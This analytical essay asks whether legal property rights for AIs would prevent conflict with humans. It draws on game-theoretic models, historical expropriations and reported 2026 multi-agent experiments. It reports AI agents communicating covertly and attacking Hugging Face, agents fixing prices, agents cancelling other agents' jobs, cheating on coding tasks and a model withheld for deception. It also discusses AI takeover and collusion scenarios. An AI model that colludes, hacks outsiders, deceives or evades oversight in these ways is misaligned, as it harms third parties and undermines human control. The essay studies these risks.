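Some philosophers want the law to protect AIs from the worst treatment in case they can suffer. The law might, for example, bar a company from deleting an AI or changing its goals without its consent, but still let the company decide what the AI works on. Salib and Goldstein model this as a transfer of 1,500 from humans to the AI when humans exploit it and it obeys. The AI then gets 1,500, more than the 1,000 it would get by rebelling. Humans get 3,500, more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone.

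This peace is a strange one, because humans are safe only while they exploit the AI. If they became kinder and left it alone, it would gain by attacking. The peace also depends on the exact payoffs. Let $A$ be the value of a one-sided attack and $T$ the amount that the protection transfers. The AI obeys only if $T$ is more than 1,000, and humans prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone only if $A-T$ is more than 3,000. Both can be true only if

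$$A>4{,}000.$$

If a one-sided attack is worth 3,999, both sides still have reason to attack, and no amount of protection changes that.

Humans also lose whatever this kind of protection gives AIs. An AI would therefore expect humans to weaken the protection later, particularly if they saw AIs growing stronger and wanted to act while they still could.

### What contracts add

Trade can make both sides better off. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it likes. Neither side would risk the trade without a court to enforce it.

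A contract between humans and AIs not to attack each other would be unenforceable, because a successful attack would leave no court to hear the case. But a court can enforce a series of individual trades, such as contracts for one vaccine at a time. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained more than the 5,000 it could have taken by force.

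The figure of 1,667 ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein suggest in a footnote that discounting would generally just mean more rounds, but it can mean that no number of rounds is enough. If each trade counts for a fraction $\delta$ of the one before, all future trade is worth

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta},$$

which is more than 5,000 only if $\delta$ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, the AI would have to value gains a year from now at no less than about 80 per cent of gains today. With one a week, it would be about 97 per cent.

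The model also sets an attacker's total at 5,000 no matter when it attacks, as if it gave up everything it had earned from trade. A real attacker would keep most of those earnings. Even after 1,667 trades, an AI would still have to compare the value of future trades with the value of an attack. Trade therefore protects humans only as long as it stays valuable.

Even if trade is worth more than an attack, each side still does better to attack when it expects the other to. Suppose that all future trade is worth $V$ to an AI, and that it thinks humans will choose to trade with probability $p$. It should trade only if

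$$p>\frac{1{,}000}{V-4{,}000}.$$

If $V$ is 6,000, the AI must think humans are more likely than not to trade, but if $V$ is 14,000, a one-in-ten chance is enough. Salib and Goldstein think granting rights early would help, because humans would be giving up profits to show that they meant to cooperate.

They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in one experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But these groups were all human, and each had something to sell. Heavy trade between Britain and Germany also did not prevent them from going to war in 1914.

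### Do humans have anything to sell?

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if humans have nothing to offer. They expect people to remain better than AIs at some physical tasks, but only for a while. After that, their argument relies on comparative advantage. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty would take an hour and charge $300. Alice should still hire Betty, because half an hour of Alice's time is worth $500.

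An AI could similarly gain by hiring people to look after its servers if its computer chips were worth more doing something else. This works however capable the AI becomes, but only if it is short of something people don't use much. People don't need advanced AI chips to live, but they do need energy. An AI that was short of energy would do better, in Salib and Goldstein's words, to "let humans starve in the dark". World energy use is about 2,400 watts a person, which, ignoring conversion losses, would run three of the 700-watt chips that AI companies were buying in 2023. The AI would therefore gain by hiring a person only if that person's work was worth more to it than the work of those three chips.

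The AI's gain from trade is also smaller than the value of the work. Alice gains $200 by hiring Betty, because she could have done the job herself for $500. If trade with humans brings an AI a gain of $v$ a year and its discount rate is $r$, all future trade is worth roughly $v/r$ to it. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, trade has to bring in 250 a year to match an attack worth 5,000. If it brings in 25 a year, it is worth only 500. As $v$ approaches zero, the game returns to the original, in which both sides attack.

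People who live off land or machines they own would still face this problem. If an AI bought the property, the humans would have nothing left to sell. If it rented the property instead, it could avoid paying rent by seizing it. The damage a war would cause would give the AI some reason not to do so, but less as its weapons improved.

Salib and Goldstein's argument therefore applies better before AIs become dominant than after. They write that "we are dead either way", with or without AI rights, if the first AIs that people consider giving rights to can already defeat humanity with almost no loss to themselves and need nothing from it.

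Assadi's version relies on AIs' fear of being expropriated next, so it doesn't need humans to have anything to sell. One of Salib and Goldstein's historical examples gives it some support. The Portuguese Inquisition singled out rich merchants of Jewish descent and took their assets. Foreign merchants then became reluctant to deal with Portuguese traders in general, because they could not recover a loan from someone in prison. Selective expropriation did frighten others in this case, though the victims were still working merchants who owed the foreigners money.

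### Wages and freedom

Assadi also argues that paying AIs wages would reward companies for aligning them. At present a company keeps everything its AI earns, whether or not the AI shares the company's goals. If AIs could demand wages, a misaligned AI would want money to spend on its own goals, while an aligned one would work for nothing or hand its pay back. If each brought in 100 a year and the misaligned one refused to work for less than 40, aligning it would save the company 40 a year.

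Companies already have some reason to do this, since an AI with other goals may work badly or cause harm. Wages would matter most for an AI that did its job well while hiding what it wanted. Such an AI could pursue its goals lawfully by asking for money, which would give it a reason to reveal them. But the company could also save the 40 by training the AI never to ask, which is probably easier than changing its goals. Assadi's incentive would then reward companies for stopping AIs from asking for money, even if that made them no safer.

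Matthew Barnett makes a wider case in *Consider granting AIs freedom* (2024). He later co-founded Mechanize, which aims to automate the whole economy. He argues that as long as the law treats an AI as property, it can pursue goals that differ from its owner's only by deceit, theft or escape. If it could choose its work, keep its earnings and make contracts, it could pursue those goals openly and would have a reason to support the legal system. Another of his reasons is that AIs' interests may matter morally.

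His argument has the same weakness as Salib and Goldstein's. Giving an AI a lawful way to pursue its goals prevents conflict only if that way works better for the AI than breaking the law, and a much stronger AI might find it quicker to take what it wants.

### What could go wrong

Mowshowitz objects that if AIs are allowed to own capital, they will come to own most of it. An AI could work day and night, spend almost nothing on itself and use its savings to make more copies. Barnett replies that humans could still become far richer than they are now, even with a small share. But wealth can also buy weapons and political influence.

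Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that rights could make things worse if a roughly human-level AI used its earnings to become strong enough to win a war easily. They argue that without rights, such an AI would attack much sooner, so in the worst case rights only delay the conflict. But a delay could still be very harmful if humans might have won the earlier war and would certainly lose the later one.

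To prevent this, they would attach duties to the rights. AIs could not improve themselves without human oversight, copy themselves freely, or buy weapons or political influence, and they would have to disclose how they used their computing power. An AI that broke these rules could lose money or the right to make certain contracts. But AI companies are already improving their AIs as fast as they can, so an AI could obey every rule and still become far stronger because its developer upgraded it.

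Fines may not work well either. In an abstract reprinted in Solum (2026), *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*, Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank points out that legal entities for AIs would cost almost nothing to create, so their owners could split a business among many of them, each with very little money to lose. Many would also run on the same model, so a single defect could cause harm through all of them at once. Identical AIs might also share goals and act together, and would then have little reason to fear one another.

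Humans could break the bargain too. A government could let AIs earn money for ten years and then confiscate it or tax nearly all of it, and AIs would have no vote to stop it. Salib and Goldstein reply that foreign companies and immigrants can't vote either, yet few governments tax them so heavily, because doing so would destroy the benefits of trading with them. But foreigners can often leave, and many have a government at home to complain for them. India's princes had a constitutional guarantee, and parliament removed it within about twenty years. If AIs thought humans had only a 20 per cent chance of keeping their word, then in the model trade would have to be worth more than 9,000 to be better than an attack.

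Critics also worry that people could not take the rights back if AIs turned out to be misaligned. Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, argue that granting personhood to the most advanced AIs would be "both unjustified and disastrous", partly because humans could lose control of them. They want natural persons to stay in control. Salib and Goldstein concede that rights could be hard to withdraw once AIs were part of everyday economic life, but they expect that people would quickly unite to override those rights after a failed attack by AIs.

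This reply conflicts with the rest of the argument. Rights reassure AIs only if AIs expect humans to keep respecting those rights, and an AI that expected to lose everything after another AI's crime would have much less reason to rely on them. A government could try to penalize only the AIs that took part, but it would have to tell them apart from the others, which would be hard if they were all copies of one model.

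### The law in late 2026

AIs can't own property under any major legal system, and American courts have refused to recognise them as inventors or authors. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", but the Commission did not propose it. An AI with the password to a cryptocurrency wallet can spend the money in it but has no legal power over that money.

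Several American states have ruled out AI personhood by statute. Idaho's 2022 law, reprinted in *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements", but doesn't change the status of companies. North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Tennessee excluded AI from the meaning of "person" in its code, in an act that the law firm Orrick dates to 23 April 2026. The bill tracker FastDemocracy records a vote of 93 to 2 on the measure.

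Bills in other states have not advanced as far. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but it stalled in the Senate (HPPR, *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, 2026). *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that a legislator proposed a bill in September to confirm that AI is not a person. Washington's bill, introduced three months after voters in one city gave legal rights to a river, lists AI alongside atmospheric gases, astronomical objects and weather.

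The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would bar AIs from owning or controlling any property, including bank accounts and digital assets, and from serving as company directors or managers. Anything an AI produced or managed would belong to whoever was responsible for developing, deploying or operating it. The bill would also void any attempt to hold an AI itself liable, whereas Salib and Goldstein want AIs to have money that courts can take away. The bill will probably lapse, since Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won’t pass AI regulations before year ends*, expected no AI regulations to pass before the legislature's December deadline.

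Supporters of these bills mostly want to stop companies from blaming their software for the harm it does. That aim is reasonable and doesn't require a permanent ban. The Regulatory Review criticises the state laws and bills because none expires automatically or requires lawmakers to review it as the science changes. Legislatures can still repeal these laws, as they can any ordinary statute.

Delaware, the legal home of more than two thirds of the Fortune 500 (the largest American companies by revenue), may take a different approach. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes a draft law that would let AI agents manage a new kind of company under state supervision. Nobody had introduced it in the legislature by 19 November. An AI could manage such a company without owning it, and so control a lot of money while having no property of its own to lose.

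## Could AIs respect one another's property and not ours?

AIs might want their own property to be secure and still see no reason to protect ours. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that this would probably happen. They aren't sure there will be several rival AIs, since one might defeat the rest, or several might merge or build a single successor to pursue their combined goals. But they think that even if a civilisation of AIs had its own property law, that law would leave humans out.

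### Hens and mice

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could violate human property rights and honour those of other AIs "without any tension or contradiction". Two AIs could agree that neither will touch the other's things without negotiating first. If humans could hardly put up a fight, Yudkowsky and Soares see no need for the AIs to add that most of the Earth belongs to humans. Assadi would answer that an AI that robbed humans would look like a thief to other AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody who sees a man take eggs from a hen in his barn concludes that he steals from people.

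AIs could consistently respect one another's property and not ours. A Virginia planter in the 1850s took everything his slaves produced, and banks still lent him money because he repaid his debts to other white people. But slaves had no legal title to what they produced, so taking it broke no rule that other owners relied on. Human shareholders would be listed on the same registers as AI shareholders. To take their shares, AIs would have to cancel the humans' entries and convince one another that the rest were still valid.

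Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose founders give mice the right to make all the big decisions and own most of the property. The mice vote by running over a board with options written on it. Nobody could say when or how this arrangement would end, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect humans to end up with nearly all the power.

The mice have a lot of legal power and no actual power, much like human owners under AI dominance. Mice can't understand a contract or appoint anyone to act for them, though, and in this city they are supposed to govern as well as own. A child who inherits an office building is a closer parallel. She can't manage or defend it, but her guardian usually doesn't steal it. But the guardian answers to a court, and the adults who run the court were once children and often have children of their own.

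How much the weaker party owns also matters. When the hotel owner Leona Helmsley died in 2007, she left $12 million in trust for her dog, Trouble. A judge cut this to $2 million, still more than a dog needs. American law allows such trusts because enough people care about pets. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's remark that animals get only the protections that suit human values and taste. Humans might keep something similar if AIs liked us, or if we owned so little that no AI minded.

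### Humans can talk

People who expect AIs to ignore us often say that we don't trade with ants. The AI researcher Katja Grace (2023) thinks they misunderstand the reason, which is that we can't tell ants what we want or that we would pay for it. Ants could otherwise do useful work for us. A million ants eat about two kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar, and she guesses that for $5 a day they could clean the floor of a small cafeteria more cheaply than a human sweeper. AIs won't have this communication problem because they will be able to talk to us.

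Grace concedes that ants can do many things we can't, whereas AIs will probably be able to do everything we can eventually. Being able to talk to them would then help us less. She suggests that even useless creatures can bargain by offering to get out of the way, as ants might leave a house in return for a plate of honey. But human owners would want much more than that. The United States could talk to the Cherokees, and it still offered them only a bargain that required them to leave their land.

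Assadi told Filan that animals tell us little about AI because nobody can make them understand an offer. Filan replied that humans, who "only have joint stock corporations", might look just as limited to AIs. He added that animals do roughly grasp not wanting to die, and people kill them anyway. Assadi answered that animals don't spare one another either, so there is no reciprocity. Humans could offer reciprocity by respecting AIs' property, but Assadi is not at all optimistic about humans who kill AIs.

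Humans also start inside the legal order. If an AI has lent 60 against a human's building worth 100, another AI that seizes the building also takes the lender's collateral. AIs that lent to humans, insured them or rented from them could lose money in a seizure and might side with the human owners. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi asks why the world should divide into AIs and humans, when mixed coalitions are possible and most natural divisions between groups never lead to war. He thinks denying AIs rights would make that division more obvious, and points to slave revolts that ended in indiscriminate massacres of free people. However, the AIs seizing property could remove the lenders' reason to side with humans by agreeing to pay what the humans owed.

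### Can AIs read one another's minds?

Yudkowsky and Soares also give a technical reason to expect AIs to leave humans out. An AI might be able to inspect another AI's mind to check whether it plans to steal. If that were too hard, two AIs could redesign themselves to be easier to inspect, or jointly build a third AI that both trusted to represent them. Humans couldn't join in because they couldn't tell an honest design for the third AI from one that would cheat them.

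Computer scientists study a simple version of this in open-source game theory, where each player submits a program that can read the other's program before choosing a move. They often use the Prisoner's Dilemma, which has the same structure as Salib and Goldstein's game, with "defect" for attacking and "cooperate" for leaving the other side alone. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes two programs that can reach mutual cooperation. CliqueBot cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. DupocBot cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two DupocBots cooperate if both can search through long enough proofs, even though each one's move depends on what it can prove about the other's.

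Neither program contains a rule about humans, but both would defect against a human because a human has no source code to submit. If AIs came to rely on this kind of trust, they could exclude humans without deciding to.

Real AIs can't read one another nearly so well. Assadi points out that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, more like brains than like software with provable behaviour. He is less convincing when he suggests that sharing weights, the numbers that determine what a network does, may give AIs no advantage over humans, whose brains doctors can scan. A brain scan reveals very little about whether someone will keep a promise. An AI with another's weights could give a copy of it thousands of staged chances to steal, though the copy might realise it was being tested.

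One side could hide a back door in a jointly built AI, and a less sophisticated side might be unable to check for one. Assadi notes that this difficulty would affect weaker AIs as well as humans. If so, the division would be between those who can verify a deal and those who can't, and some AIs would be in the second group with us.

Even partial knowledge of one another may help AIs cooperate a good deal. Duclaux and colleagues also modelled programs that learn only some information about their opponent, and found more cooperation as the programs learned more. Language models are already quite good at reasoning about simple programs of this kind. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the best model scored above 85 per cent on a test of this ability. But the programs in the test were short pieces of Python code, which are far easier to understand than a network with billions of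 weights.

When AIs can't read each other, even perfectly rational ones may fail to agree. They may be unable to commit themselves to a promise, as Fearon and Powell describe, or one of them may know something that the other doesn't. Suppose that two AIs have 100 of seized human property to divide, and that a fight would destroy 20 of it. The second AI would get 50 from a fight if it is strong and 20 if it is weak, and only it knows which. The first can offer 50, which the second will accept either way, or 20, which it will accept only if it is weak. If $p$ is the probability that the second AI is strong, the low offer brings the first an average of

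$$80(1-p)+30p=80-50p.$$

This is more than the safe 50 whenever $p$ is below 0.6. If $p$ is one half, the first AI makes the low offer and they fight half the time. The second AI can't prevent these fights by announcing that it is strong, because a weak AI would make the same announcement. It could prove its strength by revealing its defences, but the first might then use that information to attack.

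Quarrels like this would make robbing humans less profitable, but probably wouldn't stop it. The AIs only need to agree that AI property titles count and human ones don't. That rule is simple and easy to check, and human rulers have often enforced something like it without reading anyone's mind.

### Three selective expropriations

In July 1290 Edward I ordered all Jews, perhaps 2,000 to 3,000 people, to leave England by 1 November. The law put them under the king's direct control, so he could tax them at will. Decades of heavy taxes and a 1275 ban on lending at interest had left most of them poor. Edward sold their houses for about £2,000 and took over some £20,000 of debts owed to them, which he seems never to have collected systematically. He gained much more from a tax that raised about £116,000, which Parliament granted him apparently in part as a reward for the expulsion.

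Other English owners don't seem to have felt threatened. That summer the statute *Quia Emptores* confirmed that free tenants could sell their land without their lord's consent. There is little sign of wider economic harm either, partly because Italian bankers had already taken over much of the lending to the Crown.

The bankers were less safe than the landowners. Edward seized the English assets of the Riccardi of Lucca when war with France broke out in 1294 and they couldn't produce the money he wanted. The war explains this seizure better than the expulsion does. He also seized wool and imposed new taxes on his English subjects, but in 1297 they were strong enough to make him promise not to levy such taxes without consent.

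Germany had about half a million Jews in 1933, less than 1 per cent of its population. The Nazi government drove them out of jobs and businesses, and in April 1938 it made those with more than 5,000 Reichsmarks register all their assets. After the pogrom that November, it used the register to collect a levy of more than a billion Reichsmarks. A decree of November 1941 confiscated whatever deported Jews still owned once they had crossed the border. The state agreed to pay their debts up to the value of what it took, so it protected creditors' claims while robbing the victims. The Nazis murdered around six million Jews across Europe, including more than 160,000 from Germany.

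Most other Germans kept their houses, shares and savings through the 1930s, and many bought Jewish property cheaply. The regime robbed trade unions and political opponents, and it forced the aircraft maker Hugo Junkers to give up his companies, but private firms went on investing. Far more Germans lost property later because of the war the regime started.

The economists Kilian Huber, Volker Lindenthal and Fabian Waldinger have estimated part of the German economy's loss. After 1933, share prices of firms that had lost Jewish managers fell by about 10 per cent compared with those of other firms, and stayed lower for at least a decade. The total loss in market value was about 1.8 per cent of national income. But this loss came from removing able managers, not from fear among the remaining owners, so removing humans who did no work would not cause a similar loss.

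The Nazis also murdered disabled people, whom their propaganda described as useless mouths to feed. By August 1941 they had gassed about 70,000 patients from hospitals and care homes. That month Clemens von Galen, the Catholic bishop of Münster, warned in a sermon that if the state could kill the unproductive, invalids, wounded soldiers and everyone who grew old would be in danger. Hitler halted the gassing programme a few weeks later, though doctors went on killing patients by other means. Galen's warning is very close to Assadi's argument, and it seems to have had some effect on people who expected to grow old and who often had relatives in the hospitals.

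In August 1972 Idi Amin, Uganda's military ruler, gave the country's Asians ninety days to leave. Estimates of their number range from 50,000 to 80,000, and they owned a large share of its shops and factories. Amin's government handed out more than 5,600 of their businesses, farms and estates, many to soldiers and allies who did not know how to run them. By 1979 manufacturing output had fallen by about two thirds.

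Other owners in Uganda did not stay secure. By the end of 1972 Amin was taking over British companies and tea estates, and in 1975 he declared all land public. His soldiers robbed and killed Ugandans of every kind. Some of the economic collapse must have come from this general insecurity and some from losing the Asians' skills and contacts, but the two are hard to separate. In the 1990s a later government that wanted foreign investment returned thousands of properties to their former owners.

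These cases support Yudkowsky and Soares more than Assadi. In England and Germany, a government took everything from one group while most other owners felt safe, and the German economy suffered mainly from losing the victims' work. Uganda fits Assadi's argument better, because the government that robbed one group soon robbed others.

But even in England, precedent may have mattered to owners who were outsiders themselves. The added risk to an owner's own property, $q$ in the earlier calculation, was probably close to zero for an English landowner and higher for an Italian banker. If AIs behaved similarly, the ones with the most reason to defend humans would be weak, obsolete or unlike the others, and therefore the least able to defend them.

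### How groups of AIs behaved in 2026

Today's AIs own nothing, so nobody can directly test whether they would take humans' property while respecting one another's. But researchers have observed AIs sharing resources, settling disputes and acting together against outsiders.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to communicate that they were not supposed to have. About 1,200 agents communicated, and about 700 went on to attack another company, Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They knew the attack was outside their task but wanted to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. They also developed norms, using words such as "owner" and "veto" to manage the tools they shared, though they still sometimes came into conflict.

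The agents therefore respected some claims within the group while breaking into an outsider's systems, much as Yudkowsky and Soares would predict. But they were hardly rival owners, since nearly all were copies of one internal model. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, attributes only about 5 per cent of the activity to another model. Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the agents that joined in were probably already looking for ways to cheat. He also reports OpenAI's view that training them to take orders from another agent had made them more likely to defer to other agents. A company that trained its AIs differently might get different behaviour.

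AIs with conflicting aims can also reach agreements without a court. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), researchers told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different language. None knew about the others at first, and they soon began to sabotage one another's work and lock one another out. Most runs with either of two older models ended by force or never settled, but 98 per cent of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In several of these, the agents held a contest over whose version performed best, and the losers gave up control of the program as agreed.

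AIs can make agreements with one another at people's expense. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight agents competed to sell goods that cost each of them the same. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list.

Copies of an AI may find it easier to act alike than to divide things up. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents could complete all eight jobs only if at least six sent requests to one service and at least two to another. They wasted less capacity when each agent received a different random number than when all received the same one. A group of copies might find it fairly easy to seize human property together but much harder to divide it afterwards.

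AIs that serve different people often fail to respect one another's claims. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each of four to sixteen researchers an agent and made the agents share a computing budget overnight. With Claude Opus 5, the agents completed 30 per cent of the most valuable work possible, compared with 64 per cent when one agent acted for everyone. Agents running GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times a night. Claude Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times a night on average, and Opus 5 agents never did.

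Nights with such interference usually produced more valuable work, so the offenders' groups often gained from it. This doesn't fit well with the idea that AIs would naturally respect one another's property and ignore only ours. But the agents were looking after other people's jobs for a single night and had no reputation to lose. In a different test, where agents shared group orders and bookings, a rule that someone else enforced also helped a lot. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed attempts by Opus 5 teams with software that made an agent read its messages before checking out, and 73 per cent of the reruns honoured the request that the team had previously ignored, compared with 46 per cent of reruns without the software.

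Assadi's argument depends on AIs policing any faction that robs humans, but there is some evidence that each AI would leave this to the others. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a team of AI agents, one manager and eight coders, to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the sepsis cases than a single agent's program. The gap was only about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6, but Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models on another task, so more capable models weren't consistently better or worse.

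Members of a team were less likely to test the finished program, and less likely to fix the harm when they found it. Across all the models, a single agent scored about 24 points higher than a team. After Srinivasan and colleagues accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, 4 points remained. These three behaviours therefore explained

$$\frac{0.241-0.039}{0.241}\approx 84\%$$

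of the gap. They explained much less on the other task, a news recommender, and all the models came from Anthropic.

Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably solve the problem. The best remedy was to give the whole team a written safety standard and make one agent responsible for safety, with the power to change anyone's work. AIs that wanted to stop thefts from humans might similarly need to give particular AIs that job, and would have to care enough about human owners to do so.

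## Would AIs trained to obey people keep the existing order?

Assadi's argument depends on AIs owning property and wanting to keep it. AI companies are mostly trying to build AIs that instead do what people ask, within rules the company has written. If the companies succeed, human property might survive even though the AIs would have no interest in it, because the people giving the orders would keep using courts and share registers.

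### A specification nobody has time to replace

Scott Alexander made this case in the comments under *On Owning Galaxies*. He conceded that if AI is misaligned, "obviously nobody gets anything". He also thought companies had no reason to build an AI that would act on its own idea of the good and redistribute all wealth. He saw a strong possibility of a third outcome, in which an AI follows the intended spirit of its specification, a document describing how the company wants its models to behave.

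Alexander expects future specifications to read like instructions for a good remote worker. The AI should serve its users well, obey national law, avoid embarrassing the company and defer to some kind of board that can change the rules. He thinks the government would get a say on that board once it understood what was at stake. He doubts there will be much time to change this approach between the arrival of such AIs and superintelligence. Policymakers would then ask their AIs how to get through the transition safely. Money and companies would carry over from the old order, because the people in charge would be rich and want to preserve it, and because a communist revolution would be hard to organise during such upheaval.

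The argument that people would lack the time to change who owns what is weaker than it looks. The Bolsheviks abolished private ownership of land within two days of taking power, although building a replacement took years. People who were too busy to change ownership during the transition would also have plenty of time afterwards. A shortage of time might therefore explain why shares still counted five years after superintelligence, but not why they would count after a century.

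### Who can change the specification?

*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) reports that anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Model Spec, the company's specification, that dozens of people have written parts of it, and that people from many teams approve the final version. Alexander relies on this sort of process. He argues that a chief executive who wanted the AIs to obey him alone would have to replace the alignment team with compliant and extremely competent people. They would then have to retrain every important model, probably over several months, without anyone telling the government. Alexander compares this to a hospital chief executive who wants his staff to poison the 1 per cent of patients he dislikes.

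One commenter answered that Stalin took over the Soviet Union largely by appointing loyal people to key positions. Alexander replied that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, doesn't seem to have that kind of control, since the company's last two or three alignment teams had criticised him, then left and founded competitors.

A small calculation shows what this disagreement is about. If $k$ people must all approve a change, and each would go along with a bad one with probability $p$, independently of the others, the change passes with probability

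$$p^k.$$

If ten people decide independently and each would agree half the time, the chance that all ten agree is about one in a thousand. If the chief executive has picked ten people who would each agree 90 per cent of the time, it is about 35 per cent. Requiring many signatures protects outsiders much less than it seems to if one person chooses who signs.

Another commenter imagined a quieter method, in which the executive can still publish an official specification and swaps in a new one at the last moment. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) would block the simplest form of this, because it tells a model to follow only the version it was trained on. The executive would have to retrain the model, but retraining on new rules is routine. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list four revisions between September 2025 and August 2026, and a larger one followed in October. Most of the changes concerned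 ordinary matters such as teenage users, so another round would not by itself alarm anyone.

Internal approval also doesn't protect outsiders if the whole company is willing to act against them, as a third commenter pointed out. Alexander had made a related point in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*. A company always has an interest in telling its AI to obey the company, and a government in telling it to obey the government. He suggested that a polite letter from the White House could get companies to change which of the two an AI should obey in a conflict, a very small edit that might decide who rules.

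### Would the new rulers honour other people's shares?

In one ending of AI 2027, a scenario that Alexander and Kokotajlo helped write, developers slow down and humans keep control of AI. A committee of ten to twenty technology executives and government officials must approve any change to the AIs' specification. Members can read one another's conversations with the AIs, which makes it harder for any of them to plot against the rest. One reader saw this committee as a new ruling class that had replaced the shareholders, much as industrialists replaced the landed gentry.

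Alexander disagreed, arguing that Altman couldn't take over alone. He would need help from part of the existing government and business elite, who might keep money for the same reasons people keep it now. In the scenario, billionaires become trillionaires, but they all rank below "the tiny circle of people who actually control the AIs".

If the committee's members owned 2 per cent of everything, they could make themselves fifty times as rich by cancelling everyone else's claims. They might not bother, since they would already have more than they could spend. Keeping existing shareholdings would also let them divide things among themselves without a fight, but an equal split would be at least as obvious a way to do that, and many of the largest shareholders might be outside the committee. William the Conqueror kept English land law and used it to hand English estates to his followers. A committee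 could similarly keep company law and cancel other people's shares.

If AIs were obedient, whether most owners kept their property would depend on what a few people want rather than on what the AIs want. Owners could easily fare better that way, since those few people have relatives, friends and reputations among other humans. But the few would need other people's work and votes much less than any earlier rulers did.

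### Do AIs follow their specifications?

All of this assumes that AIs obey. A commenter told Alexander that today's models can't be aligned in the way he described, because they cheat at programming tasks. Another thought that models generally follow the specification, but have learned to ignore it when coding because training rewards them for cheating. Even if that is right, training could reward other kinds of cheating too.

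*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) measured how well OpenAI's models follow the Model Spec on 596 short prompts. GPT-4o complied 72 per cent of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89 per cent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87 per cent. Many of the failures were probably trivial. One prompt, for example, checks whether a bot that may only answer with a single haiku will refuse to write three. The prompts were also simple, everyday text requests, without tricks or long tasks in which an AI acts by itself. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whether an AI would leave alone property that it could easily take.

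OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. This is a serious problem for owners, because developers can't safely train a model in a situation where it really is stronger than every human army. They can only simulate that situation, and the model may realise that it isn't real.

Events in 2026 gave the sceptics more evidence. The 2025 Model Spec prohibits hacking and acquiring resources unless someone with authority has explicitly allowed it. OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face anyway in July 2026, though they were mostly copies of an unreleased model. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in alignment tests, according to a Wall Street Journal story reported by Reuters. Its problems included deception and trouble staying within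 the tasks people had authorised.

OpenAI's decision to shelve a leading model can support either side. The company had trained a model that did not reliably obey, but it caught the problem in testing and held the model back, at some commercial cost. This safeguard works as long as tests can detect disobedience and people can still keep a model from acting. Under AI dominance, humans could not count on being able to keep a model from acting.

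The post also argues that OpenAI wrote its specification for chatbots, mainly to prevent misuse. It says the company would be unlikely to include a rule telling a superintelligent AI not to kill everyone if it could take over, because such a rule would look odd and bring bad publicity. OpenAI says it usually aims to describe behaviour at most about three months ahead, which partly supports this argument.

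OpenAI reorganised the current version, from 29 October 2026, around five values. It wants models to use good judgement in unfamiliar situations that their instructions don't cover, "while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight" (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). It also added a principle of cooperating with people who monitor, correct or stop a model (日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定*, 2026). These additions fit Alexander's picture fairly well. However, OpenAI said that its existing models did not yet fully reflect the new version (凤凰网, *OpenAI更新《模型规范》*, 2026), and Mowshowitz found it similar to the old one in both philosophy and practice (*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026).

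Alexander answers most of these doubts by saying that no current alignment method works reliably on much stronger AIs. If humans survive, somebody will have found a method that does, and he sees no reason why it should be less likely to develop from this approach than from any other. That is fair, but his argument then only describes how property might survive if alignment succeeds, and gives no reason to think that it will.

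### AIs that refuse unlawful orders

A specification can require an AI to obey the law as well as its owner. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that lawmakers should mandate this in high-stakes settings, above all in government. A law-following AI does what its user wants but refuses illegal orders, whereas an "AI henchman" is also loyal but breaks the law whenever that would benefit its user overall. A henchman may look law-abiding for a long time, just as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped.

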